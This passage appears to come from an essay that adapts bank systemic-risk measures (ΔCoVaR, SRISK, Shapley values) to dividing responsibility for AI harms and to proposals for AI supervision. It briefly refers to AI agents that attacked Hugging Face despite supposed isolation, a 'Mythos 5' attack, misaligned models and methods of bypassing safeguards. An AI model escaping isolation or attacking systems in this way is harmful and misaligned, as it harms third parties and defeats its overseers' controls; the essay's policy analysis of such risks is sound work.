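Economists have tried to measure a bank's part in system-wide risk more directly. Adrian and Brunnermeier start from *value at risk*, the loss that a firm should exceed only rarely, for instance in the worst 1% of weeks. They apply it to the whole financial system and add a condition about one bank, which gives *CoVaR*, or conditional value at risk. Their main measure is a difference:

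ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state

A bank is in "distress" when its loss reaches its own value at risk. If the system's value at risk is 4% when the bank has an ordinary week and 9% when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points.

The formula resembles the one for attributable risk, but it compares good and bad weeks instead of worlds with and without the bank's trouble. A recession that hurts the bank and all its competitors will raise the bank's ΔCoVaR even if the bank has harmed nobody. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore describe the measure as statistical, not causal. But it is good at detecting groups of banks that get into trouble together. If a large bank split into ten identical small ones, each would have the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original, because all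 ten would be in distress at the same time.

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, instead estimate how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis, which they define as a fall of more than 10% in the stock market within a month:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

D is the bank's debt, and W is the market value of its shares. L is the fraction of that value the bank would be expected to lose in the crisis. The prudent ratio of capital to assets, k, is 8%. For example, a bank with £900 billion of debt and shares worth £100 billion has £20 billion more capital than it needs. If the crisis would cut the value of its shares by 40%, then

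SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.6 = £16.8 billion

Adding up the shortfalls of all the banks that have one gives a rough estimate of what it would cost a government to rescue them. Based on data from early 2005, this measure ranked Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns among the largest contributors to the total, about three years before they collapsed.

SRISK measures how badly a crisis would hurt a bank, whereas ΔCoVaR measures how the system does when the bank is in trouble. A firm can score high on one and low on the other. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm that is likely to suffer in any financial crisis but whose own troubles hardly affect anyone else. A supervisor who charged firms for their exposure to a crisis would charge this firm for a risk it does not create.

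### Dividing five points between two models

Neither measure solves the problem raised by models A and B, which is how to divide a joint hazard between its causes without counting any of it twice. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis adapt a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members.

Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time. On arrival, each adds some risk to whatever is already there, and the amount can depend on who came before. A participant's *Shapley value* is its average addition over every possible order of arrival:

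φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier arrivals and i) − v(earlier arrivals)]

Here v is the total risk when only the participants in brackets are present. In the example, the yearly chance of disaster was 2% with neither model, 3% with either one alone and 7% with both. The two models can be added in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 − 2 = 1 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 5 |
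| B, then A | 7 − 3 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Each model is responsible for 2.5 percentage points, and together they account for exactly the 5 points they add.

The Shapley value gives each developer its own 1 point and half of the joint part, so the shares add up to the total. Simpler rules produce shares that sum to too little or too much. Treating each model as the first to join gives each developer 1 point and leaves out the joint part. Treating each as the last gives each developer 4 points and counts the joint part twice.

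The Shapley value also removes the odd results in the earlier cases. The three developers who could each claim to add only 3.2 points to the chance of disaster are each responsible for 33 points. If the Mythos 5 attack needed all four of its contributors, each is responsible for 25% of the harm instead of 100%.

But equal shares are not always fair. One of the four contributors was the security company whose scanner ran the malicious package. It was the victim, yet it would receive as large a share as Anthropic, because the Shapley value measures what each participant adds, not whether it was careless. The result also depends on who counts as a participant, so a regulator has to decide that before it can divide the harm. If an investigator treated Anthropic and its supplier Irregular as one participant, their combined share would fall from a half to a third, even though their actions were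 the same.

The last-to-join figure is still the right one for some decisions. If B is already on the market, A's developer should weigh all 4 points before it releases A. The 2.5-point figure is more useful for sharing the cost of a fund or an insurance scheme, where the shares must add up to the total.

A participant's share of joint risk can change even if the participant does not. In their 2009 study, Tarashev and colleagues simulated a financial system in which three big banks of fixed size made up 40% of the total. When five small banks made up the rest, the big banks were responsible for 43% of the system's risk. When 25 smaller banks made up the rest, the figure was 68%, because the losses of many small banks partly balance out. *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proved that a bank's share of the risk grows faster than its size, if all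 else is equal. The supervisors' score for surcharges combines size with four other factors. This fits another finding of the 2009 study, that no single factor is a satisfactory guide to a bank's importance.

### How reliable the measures are

Brownlees and Engle compared SRISK's ranking of firms with rankings by other risk measures and by features such as size. The correlations were mostly positive but modest. Some disagreement is reasonable, since SRISK and ΔCoVaR measure different things, but it means a bank's charge could depend heavily on which formula the supervisor picked.

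The estimates are also imprecise. *Can we prove a bank guilty of creating systemic risk?* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) tests two leading models and finds that estimation error alone makes it impossible to identify the riskiest banks reliably. It argues that, because extra capital is costly, a regulator should ideally be able to prove that a bank creates systemic risk before requiring it to hold more. *Dealing with systematic risk when we measure it badly* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2012) concludes that a regulator with poor measurements does better to limit every bank's borrowing with a simple leverage ratio, which ignores the links between banks but does not need an estimate of each bank's contribution.

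Both SRISK and ΔCoVaR use share prices. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that nobody has done much to check SRISK against firms' financial statements. A note from the Federal Reserve (2020) finds that SRISK is generally too low because of how it defines a shortfall, and proposes a correction.

Banks tend to take more risk when share prices are steady, so danger builds up while measures based on current prices look reassuring. Adrian and Brunnermeier warn that rules built on such measures restrict banks most in a crisis and hardly at all in the boom that leads to it. They therefore developed a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR from characteristics such as a bank's size and borrowing. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the actual ΔCoVaR during the crisis. That is useful as a warning but leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Adrian and Brunnermeier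 also advise against using ΔCoVaR to set taxes on risk.

AI developers could make a similar mistake. They might take a year without incidents as a reason to give agents more access to the internet and to each other, which would increase the harm from the first serious failure.

### What AI supervisors would have to work with

AI supervisors have less data than Adrian and Brunnermeier, who had weekly share prices for 1,823 financial institutions over a period that included six recessions. The supervisors have a few dozen published incidents, many from a single summer. Share prices would not make up for this shortage, because they reflect what shareholders expect to lose, while much of the harm from an AI system may fall on outsiders.

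*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that a government coordinator collect standard reports from all leading developers about the AI systems they use internally. Developers whose failure would have the widest effects would face the strictest rules, like the banks on the Financial Stability Board's list. The coordinator would also monitor what developers have in common, such as base models, training data, cloud providers and safety tests. For instance, it would receive an alert if the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on two companies' models within one reporting period.

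To measure how much damage a misaligned model could do, Mehta multiplies the computing power used to train it by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. A perfectly isolated model would otherwise score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models. This is sensible because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

Mehta acknowledges that banking needed decades of reporting before supervisors could measure the links between banks, and that AI has no comparable accounts for an auditor to check. The proposal could therefore give false assurance by attaching ratios and categories to guesses. Mehta suggests testing the measures in exercises before relying on them. This would be a slow start in a field that changes within weeks, but regulators could not compute a Shapley value or a similar measure without this kind of reporting.

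AI also has no obvious counterpart to capital. A bank can absorb a loss with its shareholders' money, and a central bank can lend to the whole system in a panic, but no reserve can undo the release of an engineered virus. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, explore this difference mathematically. They are mainly concerned with a large group of AI agents that all run on one model.

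Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. An average of 10 will fail each day, whether or not they fail independently. If they fail independently, more than 25 will almost never fail on the same day. If they all share one fault, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Adding more agents of the same kind does not spread the risk from a shared fault.

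Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk when the harm is irreversible, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real data as the main unsolved problem. Using a greater variety of models would reduce the harm from a shared fault, but it would also give attackers more models with different strengths to combine, as with A and B.

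Regulators could apply such ideas most easily to AI used by financial firms, because these firms already hold capital. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends a stress test for the simultaneous failure of similar AI models in financial markets, and capital surcharges for highly correlated models. These recommendations depend on the paper's theoretical model of how traders use AI.

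The Bank of England's method may be easier to transfer than any of the formulas, because it requires participants' plans instead of a history of losses. A supervisor could ask every leading developer what it would do if a careless rival released a dangerous model. Some company policies would allow weaker safeguards in that situation. The supervisor would then tell the developers how many safeguards they would weaken in total and ask again. The answers might show that each company was counting on the others to keep their safeguards. However, no supervisor yet has authority over all of these companies, which would also have to be honest about plans they might prefer to hide.

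Researchers have already applied the Shapley value to groups of AI agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using it in training, so that each agent in a team gets credit for its contribution, or a negative score if it made the result worse. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used it to explain disasters in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. They treated each action by each agent as a participant and measured its contribution by replacing it with a safe action and rerunning the simulation.

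Four agents acting over five rounds take 20 actions, which gives more than a million combinations to test. Tang and colleagues found that a random sample of 1,000 gave almost the same scores as testing every combination. In their simulations, a few agents were usually responsible for most of the risk.

An investigator cannot rerun a real attack in this way, although Anthropic came close when it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with different evidence in view. It could because it had the model and the transcript. If agents from several companies took part in an attack, the investigator would need all of their models and records in one place.
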